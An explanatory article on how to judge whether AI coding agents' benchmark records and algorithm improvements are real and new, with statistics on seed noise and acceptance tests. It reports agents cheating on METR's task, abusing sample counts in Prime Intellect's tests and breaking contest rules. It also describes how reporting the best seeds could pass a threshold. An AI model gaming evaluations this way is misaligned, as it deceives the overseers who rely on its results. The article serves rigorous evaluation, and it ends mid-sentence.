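# How to judge whether AI-generated code and algorithm improvements are new

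## The benchmarks, the search loop and the meanings of "new"

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, editing a program, running an experiment and reading the result before editing again. Since late 2025, such agents have set records in public contests that reward faster code or faster training of AI models. The people who run the agents sometimes also call the method behind a record new, but the record alone cannot support that claim. A training time a few seconds shorter than the previous best, for instance, doesn't show whether the agent devised a technique, took one from a paper or adjusted a setting that earlier contestants had left alone.

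The contest with the fullest public history is the NanoGPT speedrun, where people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The official history credits four of them jointly to an AI agent and a human. The code for every record is public, so outsiders can see exactly what each one changed.

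### What a speedrun record measures

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. What it predicts depends on millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training is the process of setting them. At each training step the computer feeds the model a batch of text, measures the prediction error, works out for every parameter which way a small change would reduce that error, and changes them all a little. The usual measure of error is the loss. For a text of N tokens it is

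L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and one that guessed evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. Validation loss is the same quantity on text held back from training, so a model cannot lower it by memorising what it has already seen.

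Contestants can work on several parts of this process. The optimiser is the rule that turns the computed directions into changes to the parameters. The learning rate sets how large those changes are, and the learning-rate schedule sets how that rate rises and falls over the run. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). A faster kernel can shorten training without changing how the model learns. Training time is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, so an entry can win by having the model learn more from each step, which reduces the number of steps needed, or by making each step faster.

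In the main track, contestants train a GPT model with 124 million parameters on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The clock stops when the validation loss reaches 3.28. According to the contest's README, as copied in ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), this target follows Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, which took 45 minutes to reach it. The README also states the target as a joint probability of at least exp(−3.28 × 10,485,760) for the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text. That is a geometric average of at least about 0.038, or one in 27, for each correct token. Contestants may change nearly everything except the stream of data, but they must submit enough repeated runs to show that their average loss meets the target.

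*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest as a chain of training scripts R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, each with the time it needs to reach the target. A new contestant starts with everything in the last script and has to improve on it. By March 2026, the record had fallen from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

The records came from very different kinds of change, and the size of a gain is a poor guide to how new the method is. Record 3 introduced Muon, a new optimiser that developers of much larger models later adopted, and cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Record 7 upgraded PyTorch, the underlying software library, and cut the time from 13.1 minutes to 12.0. Record 12 switched to FlexAttention, a tool that PyTorch had just released, and cut the time from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. Adopting somebody else's tool therefore saved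 a larger share of the time (30%) than Muon did on its first appearance (21%).

### How an agent searches

An agent needs little to enter such a contest. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*, gave their agent a description of the problem, a starting solution and a script that scores attempts. Karpathy's autoresearch project applies the same method to language-model training. *Running Karpathy's autoresearch on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Belio, 2026) describes how the agent changes the training script, trains for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improved, reverts it if not, and starts over. Belio's team let it run 198 experiments without intervening.

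More elaborate versions of the loop search a tree of programs instead of revising a single program repeatedly. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, most variants begin with three modified copies of the current record. At each later step, the search program picks the best version so far or, sometimes, a broken one that may be worth repairing. The language model writes the new code, the GPUs run it, and the model summarises the output before the next choice. The models the team tested in 2025 struggled to recreate known records this way, even when given a written description of the answer.

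That result was soon out of date. In spring 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect ran two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on a newer track of the speedrun. This track counts training steps instead of minutes and lets contestants change only the optimiser, the schedule, the initial parameter values and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 runs over two weeks and a best result of 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. Much of the work went into the harness, meaning the software, rules and tools within which an agent operates. It included a file with the contest's rules, another with the current plan, and a running log that let a restarted agent resume work. The staff intervened around 100 times, mostly to ask what an agent was working on, but also when one broke the rules or stuck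 to a single method for too long.

All these loops keep or discard changes based on the score. The basic loop doesn't compare changes with earlier work, so a forgotten trick from the literature faces the same test as a newly invented one. Kept changes also accumulate. For example, Claude Code's 2,930-step entry combined a long list of retuned settings with two optimiser techniques that other people had already made public. A claim that "the method" is new therefore needs to specify which item is meant.

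### A better score, a new object and a new method

A contest entry can have a new score, a new object or a new method, and announcements often merge the three. The score is the number on the leaderboard. The object is what earns the score, such as a training script, an arrangement of shapes, or a formula that multiplies two matrices with fewer multiplications. The method is the general idea or procedure that produced the object or makes it work, and that somebody else could apply to another problem. One can establish that a score is new by measuring it, and that an object is new by checking that it is valid and comparing it with the objects on record. Establishing that a method is new requires searching everything already published, which takes far more work and is never quite complete.

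A result in circle packing illustrates the different meanings of "new". In the version of the problem that AI developers use as a benchmark, the task is to place a fixed number of circles of any size in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) describes an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, that wrote and repeatedly rewrote its own solver for this problem. For 27 circles, it reached a sum of 2.685979, about 0.023% more than the previous best of 2.685350, by David W. Cantrell.

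The new packing consists of 27 centres and 27 radii, and a short program can confirm that no two circles overlap and that none crosses the edge. It also differs in structure from Cantrell's, which had two equal circles on either side of a diagonal. The new one has a single larger circle on the diagonal, and the whole figure is its own mirror image. Eckard Specht, who keeps the reference tables for such problems on his site Packomania, accepted it. His record sheet, *27 circles in a square* (Specht, 2026), gives the sum to twelve decimals and dates it 3 August. The new packing beats Cantrell's on the contest's chosen score but covers slightly less of the square, 86.44% against the 86.45% given on Specht's earlier sheet for Cantrell's packing.

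The method, however, combines standard techniques. The agent's solver chooses positions for the centres, computes the radii with the largest sum that fit those positions, repeats this from many random layouts and keeps the best result. When the centres are fixed, every condition on the radii is a linear inequality. For each pair of circles with centres a distance dᵢⱼ apart, rᵢ + rⱼ ≤ dᵢⱼ, and each rᵢ is at most the distance from centre i to the nearest side. Maximising the sum of the radii under these conditions is a linear programming problem, a kind that mathematicians have known how to solve exactly since the 1940s. Random restarts are also a standard technique.

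Cognizant states that its team confirmed the agent had not reproduced a published implementation, and that the agent had reconstructed the approach from what it already knew. This is the company's finding about its own agent, and it is about code. A solver can rely entirely on published ideas without sharing a line with any published program, and Cognizant comes close to conceding that this one does when it says the agent "reconstructed" the approach. The cost figures also suggest this, because the first version of the solver, which cost about $2.48 to produce, could already reach the record packing in 10% of attempts. About $12 of further self-improvement raised this to 14%, but the team ran each version fifty times, so the difference is five successes against seven, which chance could easily produce.

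New objects from old methods are not unusual here. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) took the textbook conditions for circles in a square, added one inequality about total area, and ran general-purpose optimisation software on the problem. For 32 circles they got a sum of radii of 2.93957. The earlier best of 2.93794 came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and evolve code. Berthold and colleagues found it surprising that off-the-shelf tools could still improve on the best result for such a well-studied problem.

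A program can also report a higher score without finding a better packing. Liu and colleagues reported in March 2026 that Claude Code had reached 2.63598844 for 26 circles, above the published 2.63598308. In mid-August, the table in Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square* still listed 2.635983085 as the best for 26. Perhaps nobody submitted the new packing, or perhaps the gain came from numerical error. Berthold and colleagues note that solvers typically allow constraint violations of around one part in a million and tend to return solutions that use this tolerance. Across 26 circles, such violations could add up to a gap of this size. Only an exact check of the coordinates would show whether the packing is valid.

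### New to whom

Whether a claim is about the object or the method, "new" needs a point of comparison. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who generated it, however many others have had it before. The idea is historically creative, or H-creative, if it has also never occurred before in history. Her *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) gives the example of children who come up with ideas that are new to them but have been in textbooks for years. It also qualifies historical novelty with "so far as we know", and anyone who announces a first should keep that qualification.

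For an AI agent, the counterpart of Boden's P-creative is "new to the model", meaning that the idea was neither in the model's training text nor in anything the agent read during the run. Outsiders can seldom establish that. "New to the world" corresponds to H-creative. Public contests add a third scope to Boden's two, "new to the benchmark", which means only that no earlier accepted entry used the idea. FlexAttention was new to the speedrun at record 12, but it was already a public PyTorch tool. A method that is new to the world is also new to the benchmark and to the model, but a method that is new to either of those may not be new to the world. An agent without internet access might rediscover a ten-year-old technique from scratch, which would be good evidence of the agent's abilities but would add nothing to what the field knows.

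The 27-circle packing shows how easily the scopes blur. Cognizant says the old record had stood unchallenged since 2011, but it survived partly because few people had a precise value to beat. According to Packomania's update log, the page with the full table disappeared in 2012, and Specht revived it only on 23 July 2026, eleven days before the new packing arrived. In the meantime, a page by Erich Friedman listed the best sums for up to 40 circles, but only to three decimals and without coordinates. In the first week of August alone, Everett Dutton of Gurobi Optimization, which makes optimisation software, sent in improvements for dozens of other sizes.

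Somebody may even have had a better 27-circle packing earlier without knowing it. Berthold and colleagues matched almost all the known packings in a square, and remark that they may have beaten more of them than they could claim, because the original source gave only three digits. Cantrell's sum and the new one both begin with 2.685. There is no evidence that anyone had already found the new arrangement, so it is certainly new to the table and probably new to the world. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* points out that many of the speedrun's later improvements had not appeared anywhere outside the contest's own code repository, so someone who searched only the research literature would mistake them for new.

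Most of what agents produce in these contests is recombination, which means joining known components in a way nobody had used before. Boden counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one of three forms of creativity, alongside exploring an accepted style of thinking and changing the rules of that style. Her examples of historically creative combination include Shakespeare's images. An example from the speedrun is Record 62, which hashes pairs of neighbouring tokens into extra inputs for each layer of the model. METR, which grades every record by where its idea came from and how non-obvious it was, traces this one to a 2017 technique joined with ideas from the AI company DeepSeek, but still counts it as an invention of the speedrun.

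The objection to counting recombinations as new is that they are easy to produce. An agent that makes 10,000 runs will produce thousands of scripts with no exact precedent, most of them of no interest. Boden answers that a combination must have some point, some intelligible link between its parts, or it is no better than shaking marbles in a bag. Patent law has a similar requirement, that an invention not be "obvious to a person skilled in the art". Boden mentions an AI program that designed a silicon chip which earned a patent, a quarter of a century before she wrote. For a speedrun entry, the question is whether an experienced contestant with the same components would have joined them in this way and expected the gain. Prime Intellect's agents were very good at stacking known methods. When the company required every idea to pass a novelty check first, they produced plenty of ideas, but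 none improved on the baseline, the result they had to beat.

A reviewer should first establish what the reported number measures and what it is compared against, then check that the gain appears again in fresh runs. The next step is to find which part of the change produces the gain, so that no one searches the literature for a component that does nothing. After that, the reviewer can look for earlier versions of that part, trace where the agent got it, and test whether it works outside the contest. The final verdict should state what is new and to whom.

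## Reading a reported result: what is measured and against what

By August 2026, three groups had published seemingly contradictory figures on how well coding agents do at the NanoGPT speedrun. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best of 18 models in 153 runs, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record. The same article cites Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, a test in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. METR found in a July 2026 study that its best agent made an existing record about 1.5% faster.

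All three figures can be correct because they measure different things. Prime Intellect counted training steps and started from a fairly plain baseline, while METR measured time and started from code that contestants had already made more than thirty times faster. To compare two reported records, a reader needs to know what each one measures, its hardware, starting point and rules, and who confirmed it.

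| Question | METR | Prime Intellect |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Seconds of training | Training steps |
| Hardware | 32 H100 GPUs, in four nodes of eight | Eight H200 GPUs per run |
| Starting point | Record 78 (March 2026), officially 85.56 seconds | A tuned baseline that needs 3,290 steps |
| What the agent may change | The whole training recipe, including architecture, optimiser and systems code | The optimiser, schedules, initial values and related settings |
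| Confirmation | METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times, and the contest's maintainer reviewed the main changes | A fixed script checked the average loss of eight runs |

### Time against steps

Suppose a change multiplies the number of steps by a and the average time per step by b. The main track measures total time, so the change wins there only if a × b is below 1. The optimiser track measures steps and, as Prime Intellect explains, has no time limit, so the change wins there whenever a is below 1, however large b is.

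Muon, the optimiser that set record 3, shows how much it can matter whether a contest measures training time or counts steps. For each layer, Muon takes the matrix G of proposed parameter changes and replaces it with something close to UVᵀ, where G = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of G. Computing the decomposition exactly takes a GPU a long time, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. According to the contest's README, Muon adds less than 2% to the training time, whereas with the exact decomposition it would have been too slow to be useful. The slow version would still be a good entry on a track that counts only steps.

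An entry that needs fewer training steps can still take more time overall if each step is slower. Claude Code's entry of May 2026 needed 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry, so it takes more time overall if each of its steps takes over 2.05% longer (2,990 / 2,930 = 1.0205). A slowdown of that size is quite possible, since the entry trains part of the model with SOAP, an optimiser that periodically computes the eigenvectors of large matrices.

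Other changes shorten training time without reducing the number of steps. Records 22 to 24 on the main track cut training time from 3.014 minutes to 2.966 by speeding up the exchange of data between GPUs, with no intended effect on what the model learns. A change can even shorten training time while increasing the number of steps. Record 21 used a smaller batch, which makes each step faster but gives the model less text to learn from per step, so a run normally needs more steps.

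Faster steps also don't help if the model learns too little from them. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account of one attempt to beat the main record, describes a redesigned feed-forward layer that ran 15% faster but left the loss 0.04 nats too high (nats are the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). That is nearly thirty times the noise in an average of eight runs. A change to the model's activation function made training almost 10% slower, even after three attempts to write a faster kernel for it.

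The number of tokens used also helps show where a gain in time came from. By October 2025, the speedrun's code reached the target in 2 minutes 20 seconds with 0.73 billion tokens, while the original took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. The time fell by a factor of 19.3 and the number of tokens by a factor of 13.7, so the code processed tokens only about 1.4 times as fast as the original. Most of the improvement came from learning more from each token.

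Research on algorithmic progress often counts arithmetic operations instead. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* notes that developers can cut training time without cutting operations, for instance by keeping the GPUs busier or using lower-precision arithmetic. It cites early work by Parker Whitfill suggesting that these gains are substantial, though smaller than those from doing fewer operations. A claim that an agent "improved training efficiency by 5%" could refer to any of these quantities.

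Hardware affects training time far more than the number of steps. Prime Intellect could use H200s in place of the contest's H100s because a run needs about the same number of steps on either, but training times from the two kinds of GPU would not be comparable. Training time also depends on the number of GPUs. OpenAI has tested its models on the main track with a single H100, where the faster communication between GPUs in records 22 to 24 would save no time.

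### The delta rule

Even two machines with eight H100s each will give slightly different times for the same code. The speedrun deals with this by crediting a new entry only with the difference, or delta, between the old code and the new code on the same machine. METR gives an example from a recent record:

- The official time of the previous record was 86.10 seconds.
- On the new contributor's machine, the previous record's code took 86.74 seconds.
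- On that machine, the new code took 86.22 seconds.
- The delta is 86.74 − 86.22 = 0.52 seconds.
- After the maintainer had verified the delta, the new official time became 86.10 − 0.52 = 85.58 seconds.

The contributor timed the new code at 86.22 seconds, which is slower than the old official record. Anyone who compared that time directly with the leaderboard would have rejected a 0.6% improvement. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because someone with a slightly faster machine could "beat" the record without changing the code.

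An official time is therefore a running total of differences that many people measured on many machines, and possibly nobody has trained the model in 85.58 seconds. The total is good evidence that each entry beat the one before it, but weaker evidence for small differences between records that are far apart, because errors accumulate. If each delta had an independent error of 0.1 seconds, the error after 25 records would be √25 × 0.1 = 0.5 seconds, roughly the whole gain in METR's example. Subtracting seconds also assumes that the contributor's machine runs at about the usual speed. On a machine 20% slower than usual, the same proportional improvement would save 20% more seconds. In METR's example the two machines differ by less than 1%, so the effect is small.

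The right comparison for an agent's time is a fresh run of the old record on the same machine, as METR did. METR's copy of record 78 started out slower than the official 85.56 seconds, partly because of the hardware and partly because METR had rewritten the code to stop agents cheating. After watching agents try to cheat on earlier versions of the task, METR let the agent edit only one file and used a protected program to time the run, check that the model started untrained and calculate the loss from the model's predictions.

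A claim should also include the date of the record it beats. METR's agents improved on record 78, from March 2026, but their final versions were still slower than the human record in July. METR believes the agents didn't know about the later entries, so it treats the improvements as genuine discoveries, although they were not records by the time METR reported them.

### What the clock and the rules leave out

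The speedrun's official time excludes compilation. When someone first runs the code, PyTorch spends around seven minutes compiling it before the clock starts. In October 2025, that was three times as long as the record. An optimisation that moves work from training into compilation would improve the score without shortening the whole job. The contest therefore bans extra compiler settings, some of which save a few seconds of training but add more than half an hour of compilation.

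Contests also change their rules, after which old times are no longer comparable with new ones. The contest's README lists three times for record 21: 2.933 minutes originally, 2.997 under new timing rules and 3.014 with a newer version of PyTorch. The new rules ended a grace period of ten untimed steps, which added 0.85 seconds, and banned a compiler setting, which added about 3 seconds. Record 22, at 2.990 minutes, was valid even though it was slower than the original time for record 21.

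A faster run may also break the rules. In January 2025, when the record was 2.992 minutes, a contestant reached the target in 2.77 minutes with a different tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. The new tokenizer nearly halved the vocabulary, which considerably reduced the computation in the model's input and output layers. The rules require everyone to use the same token stream, so the README lists this run as a notable attempt, not a record.

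An accepted record may still have missed the target. Contestants normally have to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that their average loss is at or below 3.28, but the contest waives this for entries that change only the systems code. One contributor's tests later showed that records 23 and 24 had an average loss of 3.281, and records 22 and 25 probably did too. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, let all four stand. He thought the extra loss most likely came from a change he had made when retiming record 21, and that reverting it would fix the problem. His reasoning is plausible, but it means that acceptance by the leaderboard depends partly on human judgement.

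### The share of the gap closed

Prime Intellect's 81.7% comes from the formula

share closed = (B − x) / (B − H),

where B is the baseline, x the agent's best result and H the best human result, all in training steps. For Claude Fable 5, that is (3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%. The agent's result appears only in the numerator, so the percentage can change without any change in what the agent did.

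H is the figure most likely to change. When Prime Intellect published, the 2,600-step result was a claim in an open pull request that the maintainers had not yet accepted. If they rejected it and the best valid human entry needed 2,700 steps, the agent's share would rise to 564 / 590 = 95.6%. If someone then reached 2,500 steps, the share would fall to 564 / 790 = 71.4%. The best human entry at the time of Prime Intellect's May experiment needed 2,990 steps, and measured against that entry, the same agent would have closed 188% of the gap.

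The baseline also depends on which test is used. The leaderboard accepted it at 3,250 steps, but Prime Intellect's stricter test requires the average loss of eight runs to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, and under that test the baseline needs 3,290 steps. Since every agent had to pass the stricter test, 3,290 is the fair starting point. The human entry might also need more steps under that test. If it needed another 40, as the baseline did, Fable 5's share would rise to 564 / 650 = 86.8%.

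The choice of baseline matters most for the weaker agents. In the table of Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, Kimi K2.7 reached 3,240 steps, which closed 7.2% of the gap between the baseline and 2,600 steps. With the public leaderboard's baseline of 3,250 steps, the figure would be (3,250 − 3,240) / (3,250 − 2,600) = 1.5%.

Small differences between models in this table mean little. Prime Intellect found that two runs of the same model in the same harness were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, which is nearly 8 percentage points of the gap. Claude Sonnet 5 (26.8%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (26.1%) are only five steps apart. The percentage also doesn't show how much harder progress becomes. Fable 5 made half of its progress in the first day, reaching 3,010 steps, and needed more than a week for the other half.

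### Comparing agents with humans by cost

METR compares agents with people by cost, so it doesn't need a single human record as the end point. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more on smaller budgets, and the human would achieve more on larger ones.

To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had worked about 142 hours on improvements that add up to 9.8%. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other records and arrived at about 16 hours per 1% of speedup. At $150 an hour, it rounded the cost per 1% to $2,500. Agents could spend up to $10,000 each, including GPU time. On these assumptions, the horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

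METR shows that these results depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1% improvement cost humans $1,000, the horizons would shrink to $120 and $160, putting GPT-5.5 slightly ahead. At $10,000, they would grow to $14,400 and $9,400. METR also thinks it probably underestimates human effort, because it can't easily count the research behind a published idea that a contestant borrows. Its estimate also excludes the humans' GPU spending, which the two contributors put at only $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records.

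### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's 2026 contest, Parameter Golf, fixed the training time and rewarded the lowest loss, whereas the speedrun fixes the loss and rewards the shortest time. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, contestants had ten minutes of training on eight H100s, and the finished model and its training code together could take up no more than 16 megabytes. Making the model small was therefore worth as much effort as making it learn fast, and several leading entries improved how they compressed the model's parameters after training.

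Parameter Golf let contestants change the tokenizer, so it could not compare losses per token. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, and a contestant could lower the loss per token just by cutting the text into smaller pieces. The contest scored bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = (L / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes),

where L is the average loss per token. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, and the second factor spreads the total over the original text, whose length in bytes is the same for everyone. OpenAI's simple baseline scored 1.22.

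The score also depended on what a contestant did during evaluation. According to *record submissions*, a guide to the contest's rules, evaluation had its own ten-minute limit on top of the ten minutes for training. One entry used this time to keep training its model. It predicted a stretch of a document, received a score for it, adjusted the model on that text, and reset the adjustments when the next document began. OpenAI accepted the entry because the model never trained on text before predicting it. But its score measures the model together with this procedure, and the model would score worse without it.

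In eight weeks, more than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 submissions, and the vast majority said they had used coding agents. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions. Its staff could not read them all, so they built a bot on Codex to flag submissions for human review. They independently reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard and checked that it had beaten the record on the day it was submitted. A new entry had to improve on the leader by at least 0.005 nats.

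This strongly confirms the scores but is much weaker evidence of new methods, because many submissions were small changes to the leading entries. OpenAI found that this helped spread good ideas but also added noise. When a submission broke the rules and got an unusually good score, other contestants' agents sometimes copied it and kept building on the same invalid approach. One of the nine record entries that OpenAI highlights combined improvements from two or three earlier submissions with several adjustments of its own, and OpenAI praises it as disciplined leaderboard work.

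OpenAI's praise for another of the nine entries needs more caution. OpenAI credits it with adding new mechanisms "from scratch". One blends each token's representation with that of the token before it, and another hashes pairs of neighbouring tokens. The NanoGPT speedrun has similar mechanisms. Record 34, from September 2025, shifts token representations one position forward, and record 62 uses the same kind of hashing. The contestant may not have known about these records, and reproducing the entry's score could not have revealed the resemblance.

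### Benchmarks for faster code

Benchmarks for code speed usually report a speedup, which is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the new one. A speedup of 3 means the new program takes a third of the time. Large speedups are easy to achieve against a poor reference, so how informative the number is depends on how good the reference is.

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write GPU kernels. It gives the model 250 tasks, each with a working PyTorch program, and asks for a faster replacement. The main score is

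fast_p = (number of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as the reference) / (number of tasks).

With p = 1, the metric is the share of tasks on which the model wrote a correct kernel that ran faster than PyTorch. With p = 2, a correct kernel counts only if it is more than twice as fast. A wrong kernel counts as a failure however fast it runs, so a model can't raise its score by skipping part of the computation unless the tests miss the error. At launch, the best models of early 2025 matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

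A fast_1 score does not show how much faster a kernel was, and an average speedup does not show how many kernels failed. Both also depend on how PyTorch ran the reference. PyTorch can execute a program one operation at a time, or compile it first and merge operations that belong together. A model-written kernel that merges two operations may easily beat the uncompiled version and still be slower than the compiled one, in which case it only does what a standard tool already does automatically.

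*AlgoTune* (Press, Amos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to more than 150 problems from mathematics, physics and computer science. Its reference solvers call widely used libraries such as SciPy, scikit-learn and CVXPY. A model's overall score is the harmonic mean of its speedups, with a speedup of 1 assigned to any task where it fails to beat the reference. The harmonic mean keeps one very large speedup from dominating the score. If an agent made one of ten programs a hundred times faster and left the other nine unchanged, the ordinary average would be 10.9, but the harmonic mean would be 10 / (9 + 0.01) = 1.11.

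The agent that Press and colleagues built for the launch reached an average speedup of 1.72, but they found that it did so through surface-level optimisations, with no algorithmic innovations. Even a large speedup on a single task doesn't require a new algorithm. CVXPY, for example, accepts many kinds of optimisation problem and spends time translating each one into a standard form. An agent that recognises a particular problem and calls a specialised routine for it can be many times faster, using an algorithm that has been in a library for years.

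## Checking that the gain is real

Two runs of the same training script end with slightly different losses and take slightly different times. A small improvement can therefore be luck, and a lucky result becomes more likely when an agent tries hundreds of changes. An improvement can also come from a fault in the scoring that the agent exploited. A reviewer has to rule out both before asking whether the method is new.

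### Why the same code gives different results

Training starts from random parameter values, which the computer generates with a formula. The formula starts from a number called the seed, which determines all the values. A different seed gives the model different starting values, and the run ends at a slightly different loss. Researchers call this variation seed noise.

*modded nanoGPT WR* reports ten runs, on eight H200 GPUs, of the record that stood when the work began. The average loss was 3.27941, with a standard deviation (roughly how far a single run typically falls from the average) of 0.00145. When the contestants simply cut the run from 1,440 steps to 1,410, the average loss rose by 0.00375 and missed the target. At that rate of 0.000125 per step, one standard deviation of seed noise changes the loss as much as about 12 steps of training. Comparing one run with another therefore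 wouldn't reliably detect a change that saves five steps.

Fixing the seed removes most of this variation, but not all. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads and may add up their results in whatever order they finish. The order affects the result because the GPU rounds after each addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the GPU adds the 1 first, because rounding removes the 1, and to 1 if it subtracts first. Over a thousand or more training steps, tiny differences grow into a visible difference in loss.

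In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas (2026) describes setting the seed for Python, PyTorch and the GPU before a baseline run, then learning from another project that full reproducibility also required forcing the GPU libraries to use deterministic routines. These routines can be slower, which makes them unappealing in a contest that rewards speed. They also wouldn't show whether a gain is real, because a script that gives 3.2785 every time with seed 42 might give 3.2810 every time with seed 43.

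### The acceptance test

Because of this noise, a single run below 3.28 is weak evidence that a recipe meets the target. Prime Intellect's threshold of 3.27859 for the average of eight runs, on seeds that the agents could not change, allows for the noise. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose that the recipe's true average, over all possible seeds, is exactly 3.28.
2. Single runs scatter around 3.28 with a standard deviation of σ. Averages of eight runs scatter less, with a standard deviation of σ/√8, which statisticians call the standard error.
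3. If the scatter follows the usual bell curve, an average of eight runs falls more than 3.09 standard errors below the true value only once in a thousand times.
4. A threshold of 3.28 − 3.09 × σ/√8 therefore lets such a recipe through once in a thousand times.

Prime Intellect gives roughly these odds for a pass by luck alone, so a reader can work backwards to the noise in a single run:

σ = (3.28 − 3.27859) × √8 / 3.09 = 0.00141 × 2.828 / 3.09 ≈ 0.0013.

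This fits the 0.00145 from the main track, since ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter either way.

The "one in a thousand" is the chance that a recipe with a true average of 3.28 would pass. The chance that an accepted record is false is a different number, because it also depends on how many bad recipes the agent submitted. Because the test is strict, it also rejects some recipes that meet the target. A recipe with a true average of 3.2795 would pass only about 2% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, a recipe needs a true average of about 3.2780.

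The main track's rules, in ecosyste.ms' copy, let the contestant choose the number of runs but require a p-value of at most 0.01. The p-value is the probability of an average at least as low as the one observed if the true average were exactly the target, 3.28. The ten runs of the standing record in *modded nanoGPT WR* would not have met this requirement. Their average was 0.00059 below the target, or 1.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.12. The record may still be valid, but ten runs are too few to confirm such a small margin, and a contestant would need roughly 35.

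Leaving the number of runs open also creates a loophole. The standard error shrinks as the number of runs grows, so the one-in-a-thousand threshold would be 3.2793 with 32 runs, instead of 3.2786 with eight. An agent could keep its recipe, train for slightly fewer steps, and pass just by running more seeds. It could also run 24 seeds and report only the best eight. Those eight would average about 0.0014 below the recipe's true average, so a recipe with a true average of 3.28 would pass a little under half the time. Prime Intellect fixed the seeds and the number of runs because models in its earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the test.

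### Meeting the target and beating the record

An agent that passes with fewer training steps by running more seeds may still have a valid entry, because its average loss really is below 3.28. But it hasn't shown that its recipe is better than the last one, because the old recipe might have passed at the same number of steps with the same extra seeds. These two claims are easy to confuse when a report gives only one p-value.

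To test for an improvement on the optimiser track, a reviewer has to run both recipes for the same number of steps and compare their average losses. With eight runs of each and σ = 0.0013, the standard error of the difference is

0.0013 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.00065.

Suppose the new recipe saves five steps. At the main track's rate of 0.000125 per step, its loss should be about 0.0006 lower, which is just under one standard error. A change that did nothing would look at least that good about 17% of the time. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand would take more than 80 runs of each recipe. So it may be nearly certain that an entry meets the target but still quite uncertain that it improves on the previous one. That is acceptable for a leaderboard, but anyone who credits the agent with a better method needs to test for the improvement too.

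Prime Intellect's May experiment produced two recipes that were too close to rank from the runs reported. One status table lists a Claude Code result at 2,950 steps, with 31 runs and a margin of 0.00439, and a Codex result at 2,949 steps, with eight runs and a margin of 0.00446. These margins make sense if they are the distance below the 3.28 target multiplied by the square root of the number of runs. Prime Intellect's later threshold fits this interpretation, since it becomes a round number on the same scale (0.00141 × √8 = 0.0040). If so, Claude Code's runs averaged 0.0008 below the target and Codex's averaged 0.0016 below it. Codex's recipe then looks better than its one-step lead suggests, but the gap between the averages is only about one and a half standard errors.

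On the main track, the record is the time taken to reach a target loss. *modded nanoGPT WR* gives a single p-value, 0.0014 from ten runs, in a sentence that claims both a saving of 0.554 seconds on H200s and a loss below 3.28. The time saving hardly needs a test. The old code's times had a standard deviation of 0.105 seconds, and if the new code's times vary as little, the saving is about 12 times the standard error of the difference. The loss needs more care, because stopping training early also saves time. Simply cutting training to 1,410 steps saved 1.64 seconds, about three times as much, but missed the target loss.

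Timing errors also tend to make measured times too long, because a stalled disk or another user's job can slow a run by several seconds but can't speed it up. If one baseline run in ten loses five seconds, the baseline's average rises by half a second. An unchanged script would then appear faster than the baseline by about the margin of some real records, and it would get credit for that difference under the delta rule. A careful tester alternates the old and new code on the same machine and publishes every individual time. The tester should choose any rule for discarding stalled runs before seeing the results and apply it to both versions.

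### How searching inflates the best score

The calculations so far assume that each entry was the agent's only attempt. In practice, an agent picks its entry from many attempts, and those with the highest scores tend to be the luckiest.

In METR's experiment, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training script, largely different combinations of a few settings. Suppose an agent tests 650 variants once each, and none of them is any better than the baseline:

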